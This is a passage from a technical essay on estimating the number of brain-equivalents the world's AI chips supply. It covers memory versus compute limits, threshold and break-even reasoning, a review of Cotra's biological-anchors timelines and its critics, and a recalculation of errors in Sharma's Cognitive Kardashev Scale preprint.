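*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* estimates that the brain's synapses store about 1e15 bits, or roughly 1e14 bytes, give or take a factor of ten. It assumes 5 to 10 bits per synapse and divides by ten to allow for redundancy. Without that allowance, the estimate would be close to Sharma's figure of 1e15 bytes. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) arrives at 6e15 bytes because it also includes the address of the neuron that sends signals to each synapse.

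An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If every H100-equivalent has that much, the 16 million chips hold 1.28e18 bytes, which is enough for about 13,000 brains at 1e14 bytes each or 1,300 at 1e15. With 6e15 bytes per brain, they hold about 200. The number of separate brain-equivalents that could run at the same time is the smaller of two counts:

Computing count = chips × peak rate × utilisation ÷ C_brain

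Memory count = chips × memory per chip ÷ memory per brain

The count based on computing power is 7 million. It is still 70,000 with C_brain at 1e17, so memory is the tighter limit over the whole range of the running example.

| Input | Elasticity if computing is the limit | Elasticity if memory is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 | 1 |
| Peak rate | 1 | 0 |
| Utilisation | 1 | 0 |
| C_brain | −1 | 0 |
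| Memory per chip | 0 | 1 |
| Memory per brain | 0 | −1 |

When memory is the limit, doubling the speed of every chip would not add any separate brain-equivalents, and C_brain, which previously accounted for 97% of the variance, becomes almost irrelevant. One simulation treats 1e14 to 1e15 bytes per brain as a 90% range and, in each draw, takes the smaller of the counts that computing and memory allow. Computing is the limit in only about one draw in 190, and memory per brain accounts for about 95% of the variance on the logarithmic scale.

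Work on brain simulation supports the idea that memory runs out first. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes about 1e14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. It notes that a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can do the arithmetic fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes. At human scale, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. The nodes have about 1e16 bytes of memory in total, or roughly 100 bytes per synapse, yet the paper still describes storing the connections as a critical bottleneck. The program therefore recalculates synapses from a fixed rule when it needs them, instead of storing them all. This saves memory but requires more arithmetic, and it suits connections that a rule can generate. A simulation of a brain whose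 individual synapses record what it has learned would probably have to store them.

The memory limit restricts the number of separate brains, but not total computing capacity. With 13,000 brains in memory, the chips have enough arithmetic capacity to run each one about 550 times faster than C_brain requires, if they can read the stored values quickly enough. The estimate of 7 million brain-equivalents is still correct as a measure of computing capacity, but it does not mean that 7 million different brains could run side by side.

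The calculation also assumes that no two instances share their stored weights, the numbers that record the strength of each connection, but AI systems often do share them. Shiller points out that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. If a hundred instances used each stored set of weights and needed little memory of their own, the memory count would rise to between 130,000 and 1.3 million. The memory and computing counts would be equal at between 550 and 5,500 instances per set, and beyond that computing would be the limit again.

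Near that point, one-at-a-time analysis fails even on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the chips hold 4,000 sets of weights and each set serves 1,750 instances, so that the memory-limited and arithmetic-limited counts are both 7 million. Doubling utilisation alone adds no instances because memory is full, and doubling the memory per chip alone adds none because the chips have no spare arithmetic capacity. Doubling both raises the count to 14 million. A one-at-a-time chart would show no gain from increasing either input, but a simulation that varies them together would show the gain.

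### Errors that no variation of inputs reveals

No analysis of the original chain, however thorough, would have revealed the memory limit, because memory was not one of the chain's inputs. Saltelli and colleagues point out that a sensitivity analysis leaves uncertainty unexplored in any assumption it does not vary. They also quote a warning that measuring a model's sensitivity to a parameter is pointless if the model itself is wrong.

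A wrong unit is especially hard to detect this way. *Grandmother cells* gives the brain's storage as 1e15 bits, and Sharma gives 1e15 bytes. Someone who mistook the first number for bytes would get about 1,300 separate brain-equivalents instead of 10,000. Every elasticity would still be 1 or −1, and the shares of variance would not change, because multiplying by a constant moves the whole distribution without changing its spread.

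Omitting a factor can make the analysis look more precise. Leaving out utilisation narrows the half-width from 2.03 to 2.00 orders of magnitude, even though it makes the central result 4.5 times too high.

The range of one input may also depend on the definition behind another. Feng and colleagues report a sustained rate of 2.4e16 FLOP/s, about 1.1% of the combined 64-bit peak of the nodes they used. The running example's utilisation range of 0.1 to 0.5 assumes ordinary AI work. If "match" meant simulating individual spikes, and the world's AI chips were no better suited to that than this supercomputer, utilisation would be near 0.01 and the result near 350,000. Varying utilisation only between 0.1 and 0.5 would miss this.

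Some of these errors are easy to address. An estimator who writes the unit beside every number can catch a division of bytes by bits, as long as the unit was copied correctly from the source. The estimator can also treat the choice between formulas as an input. Razavi and colleagues count such structural choices among the inputs that a sensitivity analysis may vary, and a simulation can include a switch that selects the computing count in some draws and the smaller of the two counts in others. The switch covers only the alternatives that the estimator has thought of, so it also helps to have someone else build an estimate from the question alone.

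## Drawing conclusions from the final comparison

People usually count brain-equivalents to compare the total with something, such as the human population, last year's count or a target they expect computing power to reach. Some of these comparisons depend heavily on the uncertain value of C_brain, while others don't depend on it at all.

### Comparing the count with a threshold

The central result of 7 million brain-equivalents only weakly supports the claim that the world's chips supply more than 5 million. With the distributions of the running example, the probability that they do is about 55%. An estimator should therefore report the probability of exceeding the threshold, not just whether the central value exceeds it.

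In a simulation, this probability is the share of draws above the threshold. For a lognormal result, the estimator can also calculate how many standard deviations separate the median from the threshold. The running example has a standard deviation of 1.236 OOM, so for a threshold of 1 million

(log 7 million − log 1 million) ÷ 1.236 = 0.85 ÷ 1.236 ≈ 0.69

and a bell curve puts about 76% of its probability above a point that far below its centre. The chance of more than 1 billion brain-equivalents is about 4%, and the chance of more than 8.2 billion, the human population, is about 0.7%.

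These figures assume that the range for C_brain is a 90% range. The other readings of that range give quite different answers.

| Chance that C_brain lies between 1e13 and 1e17 | More than 1 million | More than 1 billion | More than 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 86% | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 76% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Two in three | 66% | 14% | 6% |
| 50% | 61% | 24% | 15% |

Depending on the assumptions, the chance of passing 1 million ranges from 61% to 86%, while the chance of exceeding the human population varies by a factor of more than a thousand. The chance of passing a threshold far from the median depends on the tail of the distribution, which the estimator largely assumed. "Probably more than a million" is therefore a fairly safe conclusion, but "less than a 1% chance of exceeding the human population" needs to be stated with its assumption.

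A low probability may still be high enough to act on. If a precaution costs K and would prevent a loss of L, its expected benefit exceeds its cost whenever the probability of the loss is above K/L. If the chance of more than a billion brain-equivalents is 4%, a precaution against that case is worth taking if it costs less than 4% of the loss it would prevent.

### Break-even values

A break-even value avoids the choice of distribution. The estimator fixes the threshold and solves the chain for the input in dispute:

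Break-even C_brain = chips × peak rate × utilisation ÷ threshold

Dividing the world's computing power, 7e21 FLOP/s, by the human population, 8.2e9, gives about 9e11 FLOP/s per person. The world's chips match the human population in brain-equivalents only if C_brain is no higher than that. A reader can test Sharma's claims about parity with human brains in the same way.

| Input, changed alone | Central value | Break-even for 1 million | Break-even for 8.2 billion |
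|---|---|---|---|
| C_brain (FLOP/s) | 1e15 | 7e15 | 9e11 |
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 16 million | 2.3 million | 19 billion |
| Utilisation | 0.22 | 0.03 | 256 |

With C_brain at 1e15, better utilisation could not bring the count up to the human population, because utilisation can't exceed 1. The number of chips would have to grow more than a thousandfold. Only a much lower C_brain could reverse the conclusion for the chips that existed at the end of 2025.

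The break-even value is useful when people disagree about the distribution of C_brain, because they can still agree on the break-even value itself. If one reader accepts the lognormal distribution and another thinks there is a 10% chance that C_brain is below 9e11, they will put the chance that the number of brain-equivalents exceeds the human population at about 0.7% and 10%, respectively. They don't need to agree on how likely values such as 1e16 or 1e20 are, because this comparison depends only on the probability that C_brain is below 9e11.

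Because the hardware inputs have ranges, the break-even value also ranges from about 3e11 FLOP/s, with the fewest chips and the lowest utilisation, to about 2.4e12, with the most chips and the highest utilisation. The lowest estimate in AI Impacts' survey, 1e12, falls within this range. At central hardware values, every estimate in the survey puts the count below the human population, but at the highest hardware values the lowest estimate would put it at 20 billion.

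Conclusions of the form "fewer than" also call for caution because, as Carlsmith notes, it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough to match the brain than that it is necessary. If 1e13 FLOP/s is enough, 1e11 might be too, given better software. Evidence that an amount is enough therefore better supports a claim that the chips could supply at least a given number of brain-equivalents than a claim that they could not supply more. Carlsmith also finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones, although he warns that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

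### Comparing two results that share inputs

Suppose the number of operating chips tripled during 2025, from 5.3 million to 16 million H100-equivalents. The central count then rose from 2.3 million to 7 million brain-equivalents. The 90% range is about 22,000 to 260 million at the start of the year and 70,000 to 800 million at the end. Because the ranges overlap, a reader might conclude that the count could easily have fallen.

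It almost certainly did not, because both counts use the same brain. If utilisation is also the same at both dates, everything except the number of chips cancels:

(chips₂ × peak rate × utilisation ÷ C_brain) ÷ (chips₁ × peak rate × utilisation ÷ C_brain) = chips₂ ÷ chips₁

Three times as many chips supply three times as many brain-equivalents, whether a brain needs 1e13 FLOP/s or 1e17. The ranges overlap because each includes the full uncertainty about C_brain, but any error in C_brain changes both counts by the same factor.

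In a correct simulation, the estimator draws C_brain once per repetition, uses that value for both counts and records their ratio. Drawing a separate value for each count treats the human brain as if it had changed between the two dates.

| Treatment of the inputs | 90% range for the growth factor | Chance that the count rose |
|---|---|---|
| All drawn separately for each date | 0.004 to 2,200 | 61% |
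| Same C_brain, separate utilisation | 0.9 to 10 | 94% |
| Same C_brain, same utilisation | 2.2 to 4.2 | practically 100% |

The middle row matters if the mix of work on the chips changed. A large shift from training to inference could have lowered average utilisation enough to offset part of the growth. An estimator who suspects such a shift should not assume that utilisation cancels out of the comparison.

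C_brain cancels in the ratio of two brain-equivalent counts, but the difference between them depends on it. The increase of 4.7 million brain-equivalents would be 470 million if C_brain were 1e13 and 47,000 if it were 1e17. A comparison with the human population also depends on C_brain, because a census counts people without using it.

Two published counts can be compared in this way only if they use the same figure for the brain. If one uses 1e14 and the other 1e16, the reader has to convert both to a common value, or the ratio will be wrong by a factor of 100. C_brain also doesn't cancel if it means the computing power that software of the time needs to match a brain, because that figure would fall as software improved.

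### Turning orders of magnitude into years

When computing power grows steadily, an uncertain amount becomes an uncertain date. If capacity grows by a factor g each year, it gains log₁₀ g OOM a year, so

Years = OOM to cover ÷ log₁₀ g

If capacity grows fivefold a year, it gains 0.70 OOM a year. An error of 2 OOM in the required capacity therefore shifts the estimated date of reaching it by 2 ÷ 0.70, or about 2.9 years. In the running example, the central count is 3.07 OOM below the human population, a gap that would take about 4.4 years to close at the same growth rate.

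| Yearly growth | OOM per year | Years for 2 OOM | Years until the central count reaches 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.11 | 18 | 27 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Threefold | 0.48 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Fivefold | 0.70 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Tenfold | 1.00 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

With fivefold annual growth from the end of 2025, the central estimate of the number of brain-equivalents reaches the human population in the first half of 2030. Lowering or raising C_brain by 2 OOM moves this date to mid-2027 or early 2033, respectively. A 10,000-fold range in C_brain therefore changes the date by less than six years. With 1.3-fold annual growth, the same range would change it by 35 years.

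The growth rate is an important input because halving the yearly gain in OOM doubles the waiting time. An error in the growth rate therefore shifts the estimate by more years when the target is further away, whereas an error in the required amount shifts it by the same number of years at any distance. The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same pace, which becomes harder to defend over longer periods.

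### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), shows how much the growth rate can matter. It estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew on Carlsmith's work.

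Her central estimate for the brain was 1e15 FLOP/s, the same as in the running example. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the lognormal distribution around it had "a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty". She then raised the centre to 1e16 for a transformative model. She thought such a model could need one OOM less computing power because it might have to do less than a brain, but two OOMs more because human engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's.

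That is only the rate at which the finished model would run. Cotra estimated the total number of operations needed to train it, measured in FLOP, using several comparisons with biology, called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists their medians and the weights she gave them.

| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
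| Neural network, short horizon | 1e32 | 15% |
| Model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e37 | 20% |
| Computation by all nervous systems during evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| None, because all the anchors are far too low | no figure | 10% |

The horizon is roughly the amount of experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change improved it. Cotra considered values from one second to about thirty years and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her overall distribution for the training requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

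For the neural network anchors, she calculated

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation the model performs per second of human-speed experience, H is the horizon in seconds, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and K × P^α is the number of horizons' worth of data it needs. She took P to be about F ÷ 30, so F enters the formula twice. With α at about 0.8, the value that *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives for the original forecast, the elasticity with respect to F is 1.8. An error of 2 OOM in the brain figure therefore becomes 3.6 OOM in the training requirement.

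Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She also expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years and, after 2025, spending to double every two years. Together these rates multiply the effective computation a developer can buy by about 2.5 a year, or 0.39 OOM. At that rate, an error of 2 OOM in the brain figure moves the date by about five years, and the nine OOM between the shortest and longest horizons correspond to 23 years. This conversion does not hold for distant dates, because Cotra assumed that prices would level off after falling by 6 OOM and that spending would not exceed 1% of the largest economy's output.

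The result was a 10% chance that training transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

#### The main criticism and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay opens with an imaginary conversation about Moravec's 1988 projection that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, is little evidence of how much an AI needs, because researchers may find a very different method. He expected such a discovery to bring AI sooner than Cotra's median.

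Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but he defended the method in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force route, so the date it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on the date of transformative AI. The limit still holds if somebody finds a cheaper route, because AI would then arrive earlier.

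The reply justifies only some uses of the forecast. An upper limit can support a claim that transformative AI will probably arrive by a certain date, provided the brute-force route would work, but not a claim that it is unlikely before 2031. Readers could easily take the 10% figure to mean the latter.

#### What went wrong with the growth rate

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast using John Crox's comparison of a later version of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The forecasters had expected effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the gap came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

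The growth rate has a large effect on the date because the distance was large, about twelve OOM from 2020 by Alexander's estimate. Covering it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. An error of 2 OOM in the training requirement would have moved the date by less than four years at either rate. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into the later model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

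Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because the study measured progress on a narrow task that many researchers could optimise directly. The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist objected at the time that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

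A formal sensitivity analysis might have revealed the problem, but only if it had included a range for the growth rate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Without ranges, neither would have contributed to the variance, and anyone reading the analysis would have focused on the anchors, which had very wide ranges. But Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

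The data from 2020 to 2025 tested the growth rates but not the date itself. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but opinion could also be wrong. Nothing so far confirms that a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s or that the anchors are in the right place.

#### Later forecasts

By 2022 Cotra had raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. That would probably take a smaller model and a shorter horizon than the model she had imagined in 2020, which could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. In an interview with Robert Wiblin published in February 2026, she said she expected the automation of AI research in the early 2030s. That month she also wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her January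 forecasts for AI's software engineering abilities already felt "much too conservative".

Other forecasters still expect much longer waits. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thought it more likely than not that self-sufficient AI, which could sustain itself without people, would exist within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen. Self-sufficient AI, automated AI research and the transformative AI forecast in 2020 are different milestones, so the gap between their forecast dates does not measure how far Cotra's view has moved.

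## Checking a published estimate: the Cognitive Kardashev Scale

Sharma's preprint of May 2026 gives its formula, central values and most of its ranges, so a reader can recalculate nearly every number in it. Most of the problems described below can be seen only because the preprint includes these details. The figures come from the revised text.

### The formula and the main claims

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by the power they use. In the version that Sharma adopts, a Type I civilisation commands the power of a planet (1e16 watts), Type II that of a star (3.8e26 watts) and Type III that of a galaxy (4e37 watts). The chain converts this power into brain-equivalents:

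Brain-equivalents = power × share for cognition × operations per joule ÷ C_brain

Some of the calculations also include two corrections, for the share of data-centre computing that does AI work and for cooling.

| Input | Central value | Range in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Power, Earth today | 2e13 W | Treated as well measured |
| Share for cognition | 1%, 5% and 10% as examples | 0.1% to 50% |
| Efficiency (FLOP per joule) | 1e12 | None in the calculations |
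| C_brain (FLOP/s) | 1e16 | 1e15 to 1e17, in one place 1e18 |
| AI share of computing, 2024 | None | 5% to 30% |
| Cooling and other overhead (PUE) | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

At a share of 1%, present-day Earth gets 2e13 × 0.01 × 1e12 ÷ 1e16 = 20 million brain-equivalents. A Type I civilisation gets 10 billion at the same share, or one per person in a population of 10 billion. Sharma also claims that the brain is far more energy-efficient than current AI hardware. Sharma calls two conclusions robust: that Earth already supplies tens of millions of brain-equivalents, and that civilisations from Type I upwards have many orders of magnitude more per person than biology supplies.

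### Power, efficiency and the AI share

The figure for the world's power is sound. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, gets 1.9e13 watts from 2025 data. But this is primary energy, which includes the energy in fuel before a power station burns it, whereas the efficiency figure is per joule of electricity. Gurses estimates the world uses 2.3 units of primary energy for each unit of electricity delivered. If the share for cognition is a share of primary energy, the results for Earth are too high by a factor of 2.3, or 0.36 OOM.

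The efficiency of 1e12 FLOP per joule is meant as a sustained rate for 2026. With the power figures given earlier for all computing equipment, an H100 would have to sustain about 70% of its 8-bit peak to reach this rate, and the newer GB200 about 40%. At the running example's utilisation of 0.22, the H100 delivers about 3e11 FLOP per joule and the GB200 about 5e11. Sharma's value is two to three times these figures, and he applies it to the data centres of 2024, when fewer of the newer chips were in service.

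An error in the other direction offsets a little of this. Sharma says that the efficiency figure already allows for cooling, but the estimate for 2024 also divides by a PUE of 1.3. Counting the cooling twice makes that estimate too low by a factor of up to 1.3. The tables for the Kardashev types are unaffected because they leave out the PUE.

A larger discrepancy arises because the paper uses "share for cognition" in two senses. It first means the fraction of all power that goes to cognition. In the sensitivity section, its current value of 0.24% counts the electricity used by all data centres, including those that stream video and process payments. The formula in that section corrects for this by multiplying by the AI share, but the tables omit this correction.

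If the percentages in the tables have the first meaning, leaving out the AI share is correct. Today's value is then 5% to 30% of 0.24%, or about 0.01% to 0.07%, so the 1% row is 14 to 85 times what AI work now receives. If they have the second meaning, applying the 2024 AI share would divide every result by 3 to 20.

### Sources for the brain figure

Sharma cites Levy and Calvert (2021), *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, for the central C_brain of 1e16. The paper is about how the cortex spends its energy. In the preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert estimate that computation uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. They measure a neuron's efficiency in bits per joule and find it about 1e8 times worse than the physical ideal.

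None of these quantities is in FLOP/s, and Sharma gives no conversion. The paper describes 1e16 as a count of synaptic events, adjusted for the energy used for communication. Carlsmith's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second give 1e13 to 1e15 events per second. Reaching 1e16 FLOP/s therefore requires at least 10 FLOP per event, and an energy ratio of 35 to 1 does not show that this many FLOP per event is correct.

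The value of 1e16 is still defensible because it lies within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17. But Sharma's range starts at 1e15, so it omits the lower half of Carlsmith's on a logarithmic scale. Using Carlsmith's range instead would multiply all of the paper's central counts by ten and double the half-width for C_brain.

Sharma also mistakes bits for states, writing that a synapse has roughly 4.7 distinguishable states. The figure apparently comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They examined rat brain tissue for places where one nerve fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses have had the same history of signals, so the difference in their sizes shows how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. In 17 such pairs, the sizes typically varied by only about 8%,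 while sizes across the tissue differed by a factor of 60. This range and precision allow at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits, since 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26.

With only 4.7 states, a synapse would store 2.2 bits, less than half as much. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses the figure correctly and estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes. The error doesn't affect Sharma's brain-equivalent counts, because none of them depends on memory. But Sharma also cites Bartol and colleagues for the range of C_brain, even though synapse size is evidence about storage, not operations per second.

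### The count for 2024

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 4.7e10 watts. Dividing by 1.3, taking 5% to 30% of the result and multiplying by 1e12 gives 1.8e21 to 1.1e22 FLOP/s, as the paper reports. The next step goes wrong. Over Sharma's range for C_brain, the count runs from

1.8e21 ÷ 1e17 ≈ 18,000 to 1.1e22 ÷ 1e15 ≈ 11 million

but the paper prints a range of about 100,000 to 10 million. Its lower end is more than five times too high. It is close to the 180,000 that the lowest hardware figure gives with the central C_brain, so the two ends may use different values for the brain.

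The running example is an independent check because it starts from chips instead of electricity. The 5.3 million H100-equivalents assumed for the end of 2024 deliver about 2.3e21 FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of Sharma's hardware range. For the end of 2025, the running example gives 7e21 FLOP/s, or 700,000 brain-equivalents at a C_brain of 1e16.

Neither calculation supports the "robust" claim of tens of millions of brain-equivalents. The upper end of the corrected range is only 11 million, and the hardware in the running example would supply 20 million only if C_brain were below about 3.5e14, which is well outside the paper's range. The claim matches the table row for Earth at a 1% share, which gives 20 million. But that row describes a hypothetical case in which AI alone uses about four times as much electricity as all data centres used in 2024.

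The projection for 2030 has the same problem. Sharma expects 10 million to 100 million brain-equivalents from 945 terawatt-hours a year. The paper's AI share for 2030, 20% to 60%, gives a range of about 170,000 to 50 million. At the central C_brain, the count would stay below 10 million even if data centres did only AI work.

### One, one and a half or two orders of magnitude

The table captions give an uncertainty of ±1 OOM, from C_brain alone. The sensitivity section gives ±1.5 to 2 OOM for the same tables by including the AI share, although the tables don't use it. Sharma doesn't show the derivation of the larger figure. Combining the half-widths in the two ways described earlier gives the following results.

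| Half-width of C_brain (OOM) | Half-width of AI share (OOM) | Quadrature | Multiplying the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1e15 to 1e17) | 0.39 (5% to 30%) | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| 1.5 (1e15 to 1e18) | 0.39 (5% to 30%) | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| 1 (1e15 to 1e17) | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

The ranges in the main part of the paper do not reach 1.5 by either method. They would if C_brain ran up to 1e18, as it does in the sensitivity section, or if the AI share counted as plus or minus 1 OOM. Sharma's description of the AI share as adding "approximately one order of magnitude" might suggest the latter, but its full range, 5% to 30%, is only a factor of six.

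Extending the range of C_brain to 1e18 also makes it lopsided, with the central value of 1e16 one OOM above the lower end and two below the upper end. The true count could therefore be a hundred times smaller than the central result but only ten times larger, which a symmetrical "plus or minus" would not show.

Both statements leave out efficiency. Sharma calls the sensitivity to it one-to-one and discusses how far it might rise, but gives no range for current hardware. For illustration, suppose that efficiency in 2024 lay between 3e11 and 3e12 (a half-width of 0.5 OOM) and that C_brain lies between 1e15 and 1e17. C_brain then accounts for 71% of the variance, efficiency for 18%, the AI share for 11% and the PUE for less than 1%. The 90% range for 2024 is about 29,000 to 7 million brain-equivalents, with a median of 440,000.

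Efficiency matters much more for a Type I civilisation, which is unlikely to run on 2026 chips. Sharma considers efficiency values up to 1e15 conceivable. A range from 1e12 to 1e15 has a half-width of 1.5 OOM and would account for 69% of the variance when combined with C_brain. The Type I table can leave out this uncertainty only if it addresses the narrower question of what today's hardware could do with a planet's power.

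### The efficiency of brains and chips

Sharma divides 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s by the brain's 20 watts and gets 5e13 to 5e15 FLOP per joule. This is 50 to 5,000 times the 1e12 FLOP per joule assumed for AI hardware, or 1.7 to 3.7 OOM, which Sharma rounds to 1.5 to 3.5. Sharma also says the brain outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware at pattern recognition. At a ratio of 50 to 5,000, however, the hardware would need 1,000 to 100,000 watts to match the brain's 20.

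The advantage disappears if C_brain is 20 × 1e12 = 2e13 FLOP/s, and below that value the chips are more efficient. Carlsmith's range includes values that low. With the running example's distribution, the probability that C_brain is below 2e13 is about 8%.

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's efficiency from synaptic events alone. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes per second, the brain performs 7e13 to 7e14 synaptic operations per second. Dividing by the brain's power use of 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 tera-operations per joule, where a tera-operation is 1e12 operations.

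| C_brain (FLOP/s) | Brain's FLOP per joule | Ratio to 1e12 | Origin of the C_brain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 5e11 | 0.5 | Carlsmith, lower end |
| 7e13 | 3.5e12 | 3.5 | Olin-Ammentorp, lower end |
| 7e14 | 3.5e13 | 35 | Olin-Ammentorp, upper end |
| 1e16 | 5e14 | 500 | Sharma, central value |
| 1e17 | 5e15 | 5,000 | Sharma, upper end |

Olin-Ammentorp's and Sharma's estimates do not overlap, mainly because Olin-Ammentorp counts one operation per synaptic event. He calls it "undoubtedly reductive" to equate a synapse's release of chemicals with a single multiplication. In a survey of 170 AI accelerators, he found that most fell short of even 3.5 tera-operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. He expects the gap could close within a decade.

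He also compares energy use per word, which requires no value for C_brain. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on Nvidia chips used clearly less. The models save energy by answering many requests at once, which spreads the energy used to read their weights from memory across those requests. The brain also does much more than talk while a person speaks. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to assume that the brain is more efficient at every task, but it doesn't show that chips are more efficient in general.

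At Sharma's sustained efficiency, the brain therefore probably still has an advantage in operations per joule, but that advantage could be a factor of three or several thousand.

### One brain-equivalent per person

The paper's best-known result is probably that a Type I civilisation could give everyone one brain-equivalent by spending 1% of its power on cognition. According to a figure caption, this case "already crosses parity with the human population". But the central estimate is exactly one per person because all the inputs are round numbers. The calculation 1e16 × 0.01 × 1e12 ÷ 1e16 gives 1e10 brain-equivalents, and the assumed population is also 1e10. The true value is therefore about as likely to fall below parity as above it.

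Changing a single choice can easily raise or lower the odds. The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time, with the range for C_brain treated as a 90% range.

| Choice | Brain-equivalents per person | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 1.0 | 50% |
| Population of 8.1 billion | 1.2 | 56% |
| 2.3 units of primary energy per unit of electricity | 0.43 | 28% |
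| AI share of 2024 and PUE included | 0.09 | 6% |
| C_brain of 1e13 to 1e17, centred on 1e15 | 10 | 79% |
| Type I as all the sunlight Earth absorbs | 12 | 96% |

The last row matters because the definition of Type I is a convention. Sharma describes it as the energy reaching a planet from its star and attributes it to Kardashev. Gurses traces the figure of 1e16 watts to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who spaced the types ten OOM apart. Kardashev's own Type I was 4e12 watts, his estimate of what humanity used in 1964. The Earth absorbs about 1.2e17 watts of sunlight. The result would be far below parity with Kardashev's figure and well above it with the sunlight figure.

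The abstract's wording is more careful than the caption's. It gives the capacity as one personal AI per inhabitant "within an order of magnitude", which is a fair summary if C_brain is the only uncertain input.

### Ratios between the types and the path to 2035

At the same share and efficiency, a Type I civilisation has 500 times the capacity of present-day Earth, because 1e16 watts is 500 times 2e13 watts and C_brain cancels. Type II has about 4e10 times the capacity of Type I, and Type III has about 1e11 times the capacity of Type II. These ratios are very reliable, but only because they depend on power alone. If a Type II civilisation had more efficient computers, efficiency would no longer cancel.

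Sharma also places humanity "three-quarters" of the way to Type I, at 0.73 on Sagan's index. The index is logarithmic, and in watts humanity has reached 0.2% of Type I. The paper treats zero on the index as a pre-industrial baseline, but Gurses puts humanity at 0.49 in the year 1. Since then, humanity has covered a little under half of the distance that remained to Type I on the logarithmic scale.

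The projections to 2035 concern the largest AI training runs, which Sharma puts at 3e26 FLOP in 2026. In the three scenarios, they grow 3.5-fold, 4.2-fold and tenfold a year. This growth has to come from both more energy and better efficiency. The discussion of feasibility limits the growth in energy to a factor of 100 to 1,000, which requires efficiencies of about 1e14, 1e15, and 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP per joule. Yet the chart of brain-equivalents per person uses 1e13, 1e14 and 1e15 for the same scenarios.

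This changes the conclusions a reader would draw from the chart. In the slowest scenario, supplying one brain-equivalent per person in 2035 takes half of the world's primary energy at 1e13 FLOP per joule, but only 5% at 1e14.

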